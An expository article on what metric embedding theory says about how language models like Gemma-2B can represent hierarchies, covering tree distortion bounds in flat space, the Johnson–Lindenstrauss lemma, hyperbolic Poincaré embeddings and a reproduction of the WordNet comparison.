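# What metric embedding theory predicts about how networks encode hierarchies and categories

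## Hierarchies, distances and vectors in a language model

Metric embedding theory studies how closely points in one space can reproduce the distances between a given set of items. Trees are among the structures that mathematicians in this field have studied most. The theory may also apply to language models, which represent every word as a point in a space of many dimensions. Much of what people know about words forms a tree, in which a bird is a kind of animal and an animal is a kind of organism. If trees fit badly into ordinary flat space, a network that computes with ordinary vectors might have to distort its hierarchies, use extra dimensions for them, or arrange its points in some unexpected shape. Whether it has to do any of these depends on which properties of the hierarchy it needs to represent accurately.

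### How a language model scores the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It starts with one vector for each token of the input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position. The vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with the unembedding vectors, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. In the notation of *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), f(x) is the final hidden state for a text x, g(y) is the unembedding vector of a token y, and the probability that y comes next is

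p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the dot product of f(x) with the difference of their unembedding vectors. Preferring "bird" to "fish" therefore comes down to the side of a flat boundary on which the hidden state lies.

The number of coordinates in each vector is the model's width. Researchers on this subject have most often used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists a width of 2,048, a depth of 18 layers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, so the model has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. The table of unembedding vectors holds about 525 million numbers and also supplies the input vectors.

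Under this formula, distances between tokens in such a table can change without affecting the model's predictions. If we multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten and divide the first coordinate of every final hidden state by ten, no prediction changes, but two tokens that differ only in that coordinate end up ten times as far apart. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Any invertible linear map of the unembedding vectors leaves all probabilities unchanged, provided the hidden states undergo the compensating map. Since the training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, Park and colleagues conclude that training does not determine a unique measure of length and angle. Gemma's shared table leaves less freedom, because changing the output vectors also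 changes the input vectors, but its training objective still doesn't include distance. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that proofs starting from this formula, which concerns the last layer, guarantee nothing about the layers below.

### A tree of seven nodes, and WordNet

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) illustrates its theory with a small taxonomy. "Organism" is at the top and has two children, "plant" and "animal". The children of "plant" are "flower" and "tree", and the children of "animal" are "bird" and "fish". The seven items are nodes, and the six links between parent and child are edges. Together they form a tree in the mathematical sense, which is a connected set of nodes and edges without loops. "Organism" is the root, and the four nodes without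 children are the leaves. A node's ancestors are all the nodes above it, so the ancestors of "bird" are "animal" and "organism". Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two nodes. The distance from "flower" to "tree" is 2, by way of "plant", and the distance from "flower" to "bird" is 4, by way of the root.

"Is a kind of" is a partial order, a relation that ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Here it ranks 10 of the 21 pairs. For example, "bird" comes below "animal", but "bird" and "flower" are unranked. Order and distance carry different information. "Flower" is at distance 2 from both "organism" and "tree", but a flower is a kind of organism and not a kind of tree.

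The standard large example is the noun part of WordNet, a database of English word senses that people linked by hand with "is a kind of". The usual test set has 82,114 nouns and 743,241 pairs of a noun and one of its ancestors, an average of nine ancestors per noun. Only about one in 4,500 of all possible noun pairs consists of a noun and its ancestor. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Dhingra, Shallue and colleagues, 2018) used this set to test embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with the radius.

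WordNet is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its edges point from general senses to more specific ones and no path along them returns to its start. It isn't a tree because some senses have more than one parent, so computing tree distances requires cutting some links. Nava and Wyart kept only the parent that places each sense deepest below the root. They also used only words that Gemma represents as single tokens and that they could assign unambiguously to one sense, which left 11,735 senses, about a seventh of the hierarchy.

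### A distortion worked out by hand

An embedding assigns each item a point in some space. Its distortion is the largest factor by which it stretches any distance, multiplied by the largest factor by which it shrinks any distance. A distortion of 1 means that the embedding preserves all distances up to a common scale factor. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which the distortion is at most 1 + ε if, after one common rescaling, every new distance lies between the old one and 1 + ε times the old one.

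The chain organism–plant–flower has such a copy, with the three nodes at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Adding "tree", the other child of "plant", makes an exact copy impossible. "Plant" now has three neighbours at distance 1, which lie at distance 2 from one another. In flat space, a point at distance 1 from both ends of a segment of length 2 must be its midpoint. "Plant" would have to be the midpoint between "organism" and "flower" and also between "organism" and "tree", which puts "flower" and "tree" in the same place. The best compromise has "plant" at the centre of an equilateral triangle and its neighbours at the corners. If the three edges keep their correct length of 1, the sides of the triangle are √3 ≈ 1.73 long instead of 2. The distortion is 2/√3, or about 1.155.

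More dimensions do not help. Put "plant" at the origin and write a, b and c for the vectors of its three neighbours. Then

|a−b|² + |b−c|² + |a−c|² = 3(|a|² + |b|² + |c|²) − |a+b+c|².

If the longest of the three vectors has length s, the right-hand side is at most 9s². At least one of the three distances on the left is therefore at most √3·s, but in an exact copy of the tree at that scale, all three would be 2s. The seven-node tree contains these four nodes, so every flat embedding of it has a distortion of at least 2/√3, or about 1.155, whether the space has 3 dimensions or 2,048.

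### Room for nearly perpendicular vectors

A space of d dimensions holds at most d vectors that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinate system so that one of two random unit vectors points along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each is 1/d on average, and the dot product has a typical size of 1/√d. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions this is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. Larger values quickly become rare, since the chance of a dot product beyond ±t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2). If each of Gemma's 256,128 tokens were assigned a random unit vector, there would be about 33 billion pairs, and with a probability above 99%, every pair would be within ten degrees of perpendicular.

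A right angle between two concepts in a language model is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with chance. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to several published results. One is the claim in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) that the step from a parent concept's vector to a child's is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

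The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about compressing sets of points, relies on the same abundance of room. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) states that for any n points in a Euclidean space of any dimension, and any tolerance ε below one half, some map into a space of order log n/ε² dimensions keeps every squared distance, and hence every distance, within a factor of 1 ± ε. The map in the original proof rotates the points at random, keeps the first m coordinates and rescales them. For any single pair of points, the chance that their distance changes by more than the tolerance falls exponentially with ε²m. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so once the chance of failure for each is below one over that number, some rotation must work for all of them. An m of order log n/ε² makes the chance small enough, which is why the number of dimensions needed grows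 only with the logarithm of n. The map is linear, and it can be drawn without looking at the points.

Larsen and Nelson proved that for nearly all tolerances no map, even a nonlinear one, does better in the worst case. Jain has since settled the remaining range by showing that, for n points in d dimensions, the dimension needed is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of d, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε².

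With the constant from a textbook proof, 2,048 dimensions are enough to hold any flat arrangement of 82,114 points, the number of nouns in the WordNet set, with a distortion of about 1.26. The lemma applies only to points that already lie in flat space. It cannot turn a tree into a flat arrangement, so the distortion of 1.155 from the triangle remains. For a model of Gemma's width, the limited number of dimensions adds little to the distortion that flat space already causes.

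### Distances, order and linear readouts

A network could preserve a hierarchy in more than one sense. The strictest is to preserve its distances, so that "flower" lies twice as far from "bird" as from "tree" if it does in the hierarchy. Distortion measures how far an arrangement falls short of this.

Preserving order requires much less: the points of two nodes must show only whether one node is an ancestor of the other. Two coordinates are enough for a tree of any size. We number the leaves from left to right and give each node the lowest and highest numbers found at or below it. "Organism" gets (1, 4), "plant" (1, 2), "animal" (3, 4), "flower" (1, 1), "tree" (2, 2), "bird" (3, 3) and "fish" (4, 4). One node is an ancestor of another exactly when its range contains the other's. These points preserve distances poorly. "Tree" is as close to "bird" as to "flower", and the distortion over all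 pairs is about 5.7. Using so few coordinates also requires more precision, because each coordinate must distinguish as many values as there are leaves; 82,114 leaves would take 17 bits per coordinate. A directed acyclic graph such as WordNet may need more than two coordinates.

The remaining possibility is that the network preserves the results of linear readouts. A linear readout takes the dot product of a vector with a fixed direction and compares it with a threshold. A readout for "animal" should give values above the threshold for "animal", "bird" and "fish" and below it for the other four nodes. A language model does something close to this when it weighs one token against another. Such readouts are easy to find in high dimension, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can split up to d + 1 points in general position into any two groups. At width 2,048, some readout separates even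 an arbitrary pair such as "flower" and "fish" from the other nodes. A readout's success on the words used to fit it is therefore no evidence of a hierarchy, and researchers have to test it on other words.

The accuracy of a linear readout also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear readouts for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while readouts for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

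The number of dimensions a hierarchy needs can also depend on how edges are determined from the points. *What relations are reliably embeddable in Euclidean space?* (Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta, 2019) cites the example of a complete binary tree, in which every node above the leaves has two children. Suppose the embedding only has to preserve which nodes share an edge. If two nodes count as sharing an edge when their points lie within a fixed distance of each other, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of nodes. If they count as sharing an edge when the dot product of their points exceeds a threshold, three dimensions are enough for a tree of any size.

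Here too, an arrangement with few dimensions can require very precise coordinates. For some graphs, passing the distance test in the fewest possible dimensions takes a number of bits per coordinate that grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta therefore also track the margin δ, which is the gap between the dot products of related and unrelated pairs, relative to the squared length of the longest vector. With a margin of δ, on the order of log n/δ² dimensions are enough, even with one bit per coordinate. But a relation that holds between pairs at random, with a fixed probability, almost always needs at least on the order of n/log n dimensions.

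A theorem of this kind constrains a network only if the network must preserve the property the theorem describes, at the dimension and numerical precision the theorem assumes. The bound of 1.155 rules out exact tree distances in flat space at every width, which would matter if a model's task required those distances. Gemma's training task requires next-token probabilities, which depend on dot products at the last layer. Dot products can identify categories exactly even when distances are distorted. For example, the seven-node tree can be embedded with one coordinate per node, set to 1 for that node and everything below it and to 0 elsewhere. A threshold of ½ on each coordinate then identifies every member of its category with a margin of half a unit, although the distances between the points have a distortion of 2. No comparable formula specifies what later layers need from the hidden states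 of the middle layers, so what the middle layers preserve has to be measured.

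## A binary tree in flat space

*Constant Curvature Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bachmann, Bécigneul and Ganea, 2019) also proves the bound of 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 for a node with three neighbours, and gives it as a reason to place trees in curved space rather than flat space. That reason is weaker when flat space has enough dimensions, because the distortion then rises very slowly as a tree gains branches and levels.

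### More branches

A star is a tree with one centre and k leaves attached to it. Put the centre at the origin and write a₁, …, aₖ for the vectors of the leaves. The identity used earlier for three vectors becomes

Σ |aᵢ − aⱼ|² = k · Σ |aᵢ|² − |Σ aᵢ|²,

where the sum on the left runs over all k(k−1)/2 pairs of leaves. As before, at least one pair of leaves must be too close together: their distance is at most √(2k/(k−1)) times the length of the longest vector, instead of twice that length. The distortion is therefore at least √(2 − 2/k), which is 1.34 for ten leaves and 1.41 for a hundred.

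The bound approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 but never exceeds it. If each leaf lies on its own axis at distance 1 from the centre, every pair of leaves is √2 apart, compared with 2 in the tree, however many leaves there are. A category with thousands of direct subcategories therefore needs hardly more distortion than one with a hundred, as long as the space has a dimension for each subcategory.

### More levels

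Adding levels, by contrast, makes the distortion grow without limit. In a complete binary tree of depth h, every node above the bottom has two children and every leaf is h edges below the root, so the tree has 2^(h+1) − 1 nodes. Bourgain (1986), in *The Metrical Interpretation of Superreflexivity in Banach Spaces*, proved that every embedding of this tree in Euclidean space, in any number of dimensions, has a distortion of at least a constant times √(log h). Since h is roughly the logarithm of the number of nodes n, the bound is of order √(log log n). The theorem implies that the infinite binary tree can't be embedded with bounded distortion in Hilbert space, which is Euclidean space with infinitely many dimensions. This answered a question Mikhail Gromov had asked.

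Linial and Saks (2003), in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees*, give a proof that takes about a page. They first rescale the embedding so that it stretches no distance. Then they follow a path from the root to a leaf, which passes through the points x₀, x₁, …, x_h, and compare pairs of nodes p and q on it whose separation is 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. Let m be the node halfway between p and q. The quantity

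|x_p − 2x_m + x_q| / (q − p)

measures how much the path bends at m. It is zero when x_m is exactly the midpoint of x_p and x_q.

A path can't bend strongly at every scale. For any three vectors a, b and c,

|a − 2b + c|² + |a − c|² = 2|a − b|² + 2|b − c|².

Let a = x_p, b = x_m and c = x_q in the equation, and divide both sides by (q − p)². Define the speed of a stretch of path as the distance between its embedded endpoints divided by its number of edges. The squared bend then equals the average squared speed of the two halves minus the squared speed of the whole, so every bend lowers the speed at the next larger scale. Speed is at most 1 for a single edge and never below 0, and a path of h edges has about log₂ h scales. The squared bend, averaged over scales and positions, is therefore at most of order 1/log h.

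Because the tree branches, an embedding that keeps certain paths nearly straight must badly shorten some distances. Suppose a path runs from u through its midpoint v to w. Since v has two children, there is another node w′ just as far below v on the other branch. If the embedded path from u to w is nearly straight, w lies close to the point reached by extending the line from u to v by its own length. If the path from u to w′ is also nearly straight, w′ lies close to the same point. In the tree, however, w and w′ are as far apart as u and w. Linial and Saks choose the path and the position of v at random and show that, for some choice, both bends are at most of order 1/√(log h). The embedding therefore shrinks the distance between w and w′ by a factor of at least order √(log h), which proves the theorem.

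The constants in this argument are small. If N is the number of pairs (p, q) on a path, the proof gives a distortion of at least ½·√(N/h). This bound first exceeds 1 at a depth of 58, and a complete binary tree of that depth has more than 10¹⁷ nodes. The bound reaches 2 at a depth of about 262,000. For a hierarchy with tens of thousands of nodes, a single node with three neighbours gives a stronger lower bound than the theorem does with these constants.

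Lee, Naor and Peres (2007) proved in *Trees and Markov convexity* that an infinite tree embeds in Hilbert space with bounded distortion unless it contains copies of arbitrarily large complete binary trees, all with distortion below some common limit. For example, a chain with one extra leaf on every node embeds with bounded distortion, however long the chain is.

### The leaves alone fit exactly

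The proof derives the shortened distance by considering u, v, w and w′ together, and these nodes lie on three levels. If we keep only the leaves of a balanced tree, flat space can reproduce their distances exactly. These distances form an ultrametric, meaning the two longest sides of every triangle are equal. In the seven-node tree from the previous section, for example, "flower" and "tree" are 2 apart, and both are 4 from "bird".

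We can make an exact copy by giving every node of the tree its own axis. A node's height t is the number of levels it is above the leaves, and its weight is √(4t+2). A leaf's vector is the sum of the weighted axes of all the nodes from the leaf up to the root. In the small tree, the weights are √2 for the four leaves, √6 for "plant" and "animal", and √10 for "organism". The vector for "flower" has √2 on its own axis, √6 on the "plant" axis and √10 on the "organism" axis.

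"Flower" and "tree" share everything except their own axes, so their squared distance is 2 + 2 = 4 and their distance is 2. "Flower" and "bird" share only the root, so their squared distance is 2 + 6 + 2 + 6 = 16 and their distance is 4. These distances match the tree distances, and the match holds at every depth because the first m terms of 2 + 6 + 10 + … add up to 2m². Two leaves whose paths meet m levels up have a squared distance of 2m² + 2m² = (2m)², so their distance is 2m, the same as their tree distance.

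The four leaves form a tetrahedron with two edges of length 2 and four edges of length 4. In general, k leaves span k − 1 dimensions, because each leaf has its own axis. The distances between points in flat space determine their arrangement up to rotation, reflection and shifting, so any exact copy has the same shape. A space of 2,048 dimensions can therefore hold exact copies of at most 2,049 leaves. For larger sets, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives approximate copies.

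### The cost of joining the levels

The same idea gives a good embedding of the whole tree. We build the vector of an inner node as if the tree ended at its level, so the node itself gets weight √2, its parent √6, its grandparent √10, and so on. Distances within each level are then exact. Distances between levels never shrink, because if two nodes lie a and b edges below their closest common ancestor, their squared distance is at least 2a² + 2b², which is never less than (a + b)².

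Some distances do stretch, and edges between parent and child stretch the most. Moving from a parent to its child adds the child's own axis, which contributes 2 to the squared length. It also raises the weight of every ancestor, because each is now one level further away. The ancestor s levels above the parent contributes (√(4s+6) − √(4s+2))², or about 1/(s+1). Over h levels these contributions add up to roughly the natural logarithm of h, so an edge at the bottom has a length of about √(ln h + 2.7) instead of 1.

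Bourgain gave an embedding of this type that weights an ancestor t levels up by √(t+1). Its distortion is bounded within each level and grows as √(log h) along branches, so the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor.

With the weights √2, √6, √10 and so on, a tree with 20 levels below the root has a distortion of less than 2.4. The distortion is about 3.1 with a thousand levels and about 4.1 with a million. The calculation does not depend on the number of children per node, so these figures hold for any tree of the same depth.

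Depth is a poor measure for trees that are mostly one long chain, since h can then be almost as large as n. Linial, Magen and Saks showed in *Low distortion euclidean embeddings of trees* that a distortion of order log log n is enough for every tree with n nodes. In 1999 Jiří Matoušek published a proof that √(log log n) is enough, which matches Bourgain's lower bound for complete binary trees up to a constant. With logarithms to base 2, √(log log n) is 2.0 for the 82,114 nouns of the WordNet test set and 2.3 for a tree a million times as large.

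### Expander graphs and a misquoted bound

Graphs with loops can require much more distortion than trees. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (Popescu, 2026) states that the worst-case distortion is of order √(log log n) for trees with n nodes and of order log n for graphs in general. Bourgain had already proved that distortion of order log n is always enough, and some graphs, such as expanders, need that much.

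In an expander with n nodes, every node has the same small number of neighbours, but the number of edges leaving any set of up to half the nodes is at least a fixed fraction of the set's size. Because each node has few neighbours, only a few nodes can be close to it, and most pairs are at a distance of order log n. If we place the nodes in flat space so that no edge is longer than 1, the many edges between large parts of the graph prevent any large part from being far from the rest. The average squared distance over all pairs then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n, so a typical distance shrinks by a factor of order log n. The argument fails for a binary tree, because removing one edge at the root separates almost half the nodes from the rest.

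Some machine-learning papers attribute the larger bound to trees. *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space* (Weber, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) states that embedding trees in Euclidean space of any dimension requires a distortion of order log n. It cites a 1995 paper by Linial, London and Rabinovich, whose lower bound of that order is for expanders. *GeoDM* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing image datasets, gives the bound for trees as log n in the text of an appendix and as √(log n) in a lemma a few pages later in the same appendix.

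Both figures contradict the upper bound for trees. The square root may come from the notation of Linial and Saks, who write √(log n) where n is the depth of the tree, not its number of nodes. *GeoDM* lists their note in its references.

The error exaggerates the effect that Li and colleagues want to explain. They argue that flat space distorts a region of hyperbolic space by a factor that grows at least linearly with the region's radius R, since the region contains trees with exponentially many nodes. With the correct bound for trees, the same argument gives growth of only √(log R). For a tree with 82,114 nodes, log₂ n is about 16, but the embedding above has a distortion below 2.4 if the tree has at most 20 levels. Trees fit better in hyperbolic space, where distortion can be arbitrarily close to 1, but the advantage over high-dimensional flat space is a small factor.

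### When dimensions are few

A more common explanation for why trees embed poorly in flat space is lack of room. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, so a tree drawn in the plane soon runs out of space. This is correct for a small, fixed number of dimensions, and the resulting distortion can be far larger than any in the previous sections.

The simplest case is again a star with n nodes. We can scale the embedding so that no distance shrinks. The leaves are then at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap. If the distortion is D, all leaves lie within distance D of the centre, and the balls fit inside a ball of radius D + 1. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so n − 1 ≤ (D + 1)^d. The distortion must therefore be at least (n − 1)^(1/d) − 1, or roughly n^(1/d).

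In the other direction, *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces* (Gupta, 2000) proved that a distortion of order n^(1/(d−1)) is enough for every tree, including those with edges of different lengths. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) narrowed the gap in the plane, where it is widest, by showing that a distortion of order √n is enough for trees with edges of length 1. The construction places the root at the tip of a wedge and divides the wedge among the subtrees in proportion to their numbers of nodes. It then shifts nodes upwards by varying amounts to separate those that would otherwise be crowded together on one level.

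For n = 82,114, the number of WordNet nouns, the two formulas give the following values, with constant factors omitted.

| Dimensions d | Packing bound, n^(1/d) | Gupta's upper bound, n^(1/(d−1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 287 | 82,114 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 2,048 | 1.006 | 1.006 |

The omitted constants can depend on d, so the values for many dimensions do not estimate the actual distortion. From 79 dimensions on, for example, n^(1/d) is below 1.155, and no tree that contains a node with three neighbours can be embedded with distortion that low. The table does show that lack of room is the main problem in the plane but hardly matters by a few dozen dimensions.

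The packing bound also describes a star, the worst tree of a given size, whereas WordNet's nouns have nine ancestors on average. Many of them can therefore lie further from the root, where there is more room. For a tree with 82,114 nodes and 16 levels, the same volume argument gives a lower bound of only about 9 on the distortion in the plane. The true minimum may be higher, and it depends on the tree's shape as well as its size. Chakrabarti and Khot (2005) proved in *Combinatorial Theorems about Embedding Trees on the Real Line* that, even for embeddings on a line, the least possible distortion can be arbitrarily low or high among trees whose nodes have a bounded number of neighbours.

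We should expect large errors in the distances when we draw a network's hierarchy in two dimensions or project its hidden states onto a few directions before measuring, whatever geometry the network uses. Distances that look wrong after projection may have been nearly right before it.

### At the width of a language model

At Gemma-2B's width of 2,048, we can put upper and lower limits on the distortion of a tree with 82,114 nodes and at most 20 levels below its root. The embedding with one axis per node has a distortion below 2.4. Compressing it to 2,048 dimensions with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma multiplies the distortion by at most about 1.26, so the upper limit is about 3. The lower limit is 1.155 if some node has three neighbours, and 1.41 if some node has a hundred.

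These limits apply to the worst pair of distances, and an embedding can do much better on average. In the 20-level embedding, all distances within a level are exact before compression, and the largest stretch occurs on edges near the bottom. A network that only needed to compare concepts at the same level of generality, such as species with species, could therefore preserve their distances except for the distortion added by compression. A network could also represent the square roots of distances instead of the distances themselves, because flat space can reproduce these exactly for any tree.

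The theorem rules out an exact copy of the whole hierarchy in flat space, but it leaves open whether a model of this width keeps distances approximately, keeps them only among the leaves, or ignores them. It doesn't force the model to use curved space or to give up tree distances for practical purposes. If researchers measured a distortion of 10 between such a hierarchy and a model's full hidden states, the flatness of the space would not explain it, because a flat arrangement with a distortion of about 3 is possible.

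## WordNet nouns in hyperbolic space

Embedding a tree the size of WordNet's noun hierarchy in flat space distorts its distances, however many dimensions are available. Two-dimensional hyperbolic space can hold any tree with a distortion as close to 1 as we like. This is the main argument for giving neural networks curved representations of hierarchies. WordNet's nouns became the standard test of it, but the best-known comparison greatly understated how well flat space does with 50 dimensions or more.

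### The Poincaré disk

The Poincaré disk is a map of the two-dimensional hyperbolic plane. Every point of the plane appears somewhere inside a circle of radius 1, and the map shrinks distances more and more towards the rim, which is infinitely far from the centre. The true distance between two points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²))),

where |u| is the distance from the centre as measured on the map, and arcosh is the inverse of cosh r = (e^r + e^(−r))/2. The same formula in more dimensions gives the Poincaré ball. Near the rim the denominator is close to zero, so a short step on the map covers a long distance. Points that lie 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 from the centre on the map have true distances of 2.9, 5.3 and 7.6.

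A circle of true radius r in the hyperbolic plane has circumference 2π·sinh r, which grows exponentially with r. At radius 10 the circumference is about 69,200, compared with 63 in the flat plane. The number of nodes in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so the nodes need not become more crowded if each level lies a fixed distance further out than the one before.

The distances between branches also come out right. In a tree, the path from one child to its sibling runs through their parent. For two points at distance r from the centre, in directions that differ by an angle θ, Alvarado (2026), in *What Survives Composition?*, gives the distance for large r as approximately

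2r + 2·ln sin(θ/2).

The second term is negative, so the direct route is shorter than the route through the centre, but the saving levels off as r grows. For three leaves placed 120 degrees apart around a centre, it approaches 0.29. The distortion of this star is 1.12 when its edges have length 1 and 1.03 when they have length 5. In flat space it is 1.155 at every scale. A small region of hyperbolic space is almost flat, so an embedding benefits from the curvature only if it spreads out far enough.

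### Sarkar's construction

In 2011 Rik Sarkar used this property to embed any tree in the hyperbolic plane. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. We choose one length τ for all edges, put the root at the centre of the disk, and place its children at equal angles on a circle of radius τ. To place the children of the next node, we apply a reflection that moves this node to the centre. Reflections preserve hyperbolic distances, so the node's parent now lies on the circle of radius τ around the centre. We place the children on the same circle so that they and the parent are equally spaced. We then undo the reflection and go on to the next node, completing the embedding in one pass over the tree.

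Every edge has length exactly τ. Longer paths are slightly too short, because the direct route cuts each corner, but the loss at each corner stays bounded while the edges can be as long as we like. If no node has more than k neighbours, the choice

τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2·ln(2k/π)

guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + ε. In the seven-node tree of organisms, no node has more than three neighbours, and a distortion of 1.1 calls for τ = 14.2. The formula covers the worst case, so particular trees can need much less. For the star with three leaves, edges of length 1.5 already bring the distortion below 1.1.

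### The price in precision

A point at true distance r from the centre appears on the map at distance tanh(r/2) from the centre, about 2e^(−r) from the rim. With τ = 14.2, the leaves of the seven-node tree are at r = 28.5, so they appear less than a trillionth of the disk's radius from the rim.

Computers round such numbers to 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which corresponds to r = 25·ln 2 ≈ 17.3. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁸, which limits the radius to 9·ln 2 ≈ 6.2. For 64-bit numbers, *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* (Mishne, Wan and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at about 38. The seven-node tree at τ = 14.2 therefore doesn't fit on a disk with 32-bit coordinates.

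De Sa and colleagues showed that representing a distance of d in hyperbolic space takes a number of bits proportional to d, whereas flat space needs only about log d. Sarkar's construction therefore needs on the order of (ℓ/ε)·log k bits per coordinate, where ℓ is the length of the longest path in the tree. They also proved that some trees need this many bits in any hyperbolic embedding with that distortion. Adding branches requires few extra bits, because k appears only inside a logarithm. Long chains require many, even though a flat line can hold a chain of any length exactly.

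De Sa and colleagues needed almost 500 bits per coordinate to embed WordNet in two dimensions, and 32 in ten dimensions. With more dimensions, a node's children can be further apart in angle, so the edges can be shorter and the coordinates need fewer bits. The gain stops at about log k dimensions, beyond which the number of bits depends only on the path length.

Later algorithms reduce this problem but do not remove it. To separate the children in more than two dimensions, De Sa and colleagues placed them at corners of a hypercube, using a code that works only in certain dimensions. In *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) instead use gradient descent to push each child away from its nearest neighbour. This works in any dimension and allows shorter edges. They also store each coordinate as a sum of several ordinary floating-point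 numbers, for extra precision on graphics processors that do not support longer number formats.

### Nickel and Kiela's comparison, and its reproduction

Constructions such as Sarkar's require the tree as input. In *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017), Nickel and Kiela instead learned the positions of WordNet's nouns by gradient descent in the Poincaré ball. They trained on the noun–ancestor pairs of the WordNet test set. For each pair, the training gives the ancestor and ten randomly chosen non-ancestors weights of exp(−d), where d is the distance from the noun, and increases the ancestor's share of the total weight. If a step takes a point out of the ball, the program puts it back 10⁻⁵ inside the boundary, which limits its hyperbolic distance from the center to about 12.2.

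For each noun, the test ranks all the others by distance. Mean average precision is 100% if every noun is closer to all its ancestors than to any other noun, and it falls as other nouns rank above ancestors. A remote ancestor counts as much as a parent, so an embedding that reproduced tree distances perfectly would score badly, because a noun's siblings are two edges away and its ancestors beyond its grandparent are further. The test therefore doesn't measure distortion, and bounds on distortion don't predict the scores.

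Nickel and Kiela reported a mean average precision of 82.3% for the Poincaré ball with 5 dimensions, but only 16.8% for flat space with 200. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the experiment with Nickel and Kiela's released code. The table gives mean average precision in per cent. The "Original" column shows the 2017 scores, and the other columns show those from the reproduction.

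| Dimensions | Flat, original | Flat | Flat, inside a unit ball | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 85.6 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 88.7 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 88.9 | 10.6 | 89.3 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 91.7 | 12.0 | 89.2 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 92.2 | 12.5 | 89.3 |

The reproduction confirms that hyperbolic space is far better with 5 to 20 dimensions. The two spaces are level with 50 dimensions, and flat space is slightly better with 100 or more. Flat space has a clearer advantage in the average rank of an ancestor among the nouns that are not ancestors, where lower is better. At 50 dimensions, this rank is 1.8 in flat space and 4.9 in the Poincaré ball.

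Bansal and Benton suspect that the original program kept the flat vectors inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that Poincaré coordinates require but flat ones don't. When they imposed this limit, the scores dropped to nearly the original values. With 100 dimensions, a maximum radius of 2 gave 38.3% and a maximum of 5 gave 92.3%, as good as no limit. Nickel and Kiela replied on GitHub that a form of regularization had lowered the flat scores and that the released code no longer used it by default. They had not given details when Bansal and Benton published.

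Any good arrangement can fit within the limit. Precision depends only on the order of the distances, so the arrangement that scored 92.2% would score the same if we shrank it to fit inside the unit ball. But the training objective also depends on the sizes of the distances. For flat space, Nickel and Kiela used the squared distance as d, which can't exceed 4 inside a unit ball. Even the furthest noun then has at least e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of the weight of a noun at distance zero, so training probably can't separate ancestors from other nouns strongly enough. In the Poincaré ball, distances could reach 24. If Bansal and Benton's suspicion is right, the original experiment compared two ranges of distance as well as two geometries.

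### Why five flat dimensions are too few

A calculation with the root explains much of the difference in low dimensions. WordNet's root noun, "entity", is an ancestor of every other noun, so a perfect score requires each leaf to be closer to "entity" than to any other leaf. In the triangle formed by "entity" and two leaves, the side between the leaves must then be the longest, which means the angle at "entity" must be larger than 60 degrees.

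The kissing number is the greatest number of directions that can all be at least 60 degrees apart, which is also the greatest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. In five dimensions it is at most 44, while WordNet has tens of thousands of leaves. In 24 dimensions it is 196,560, more than the number of nouns in WordNet. The descendants of other ancestors must meet similar conditions, so 24 dimensions may not be enough. Still, this increase fits the sharp rise in the flat scores between 20 and 50 dimensions.

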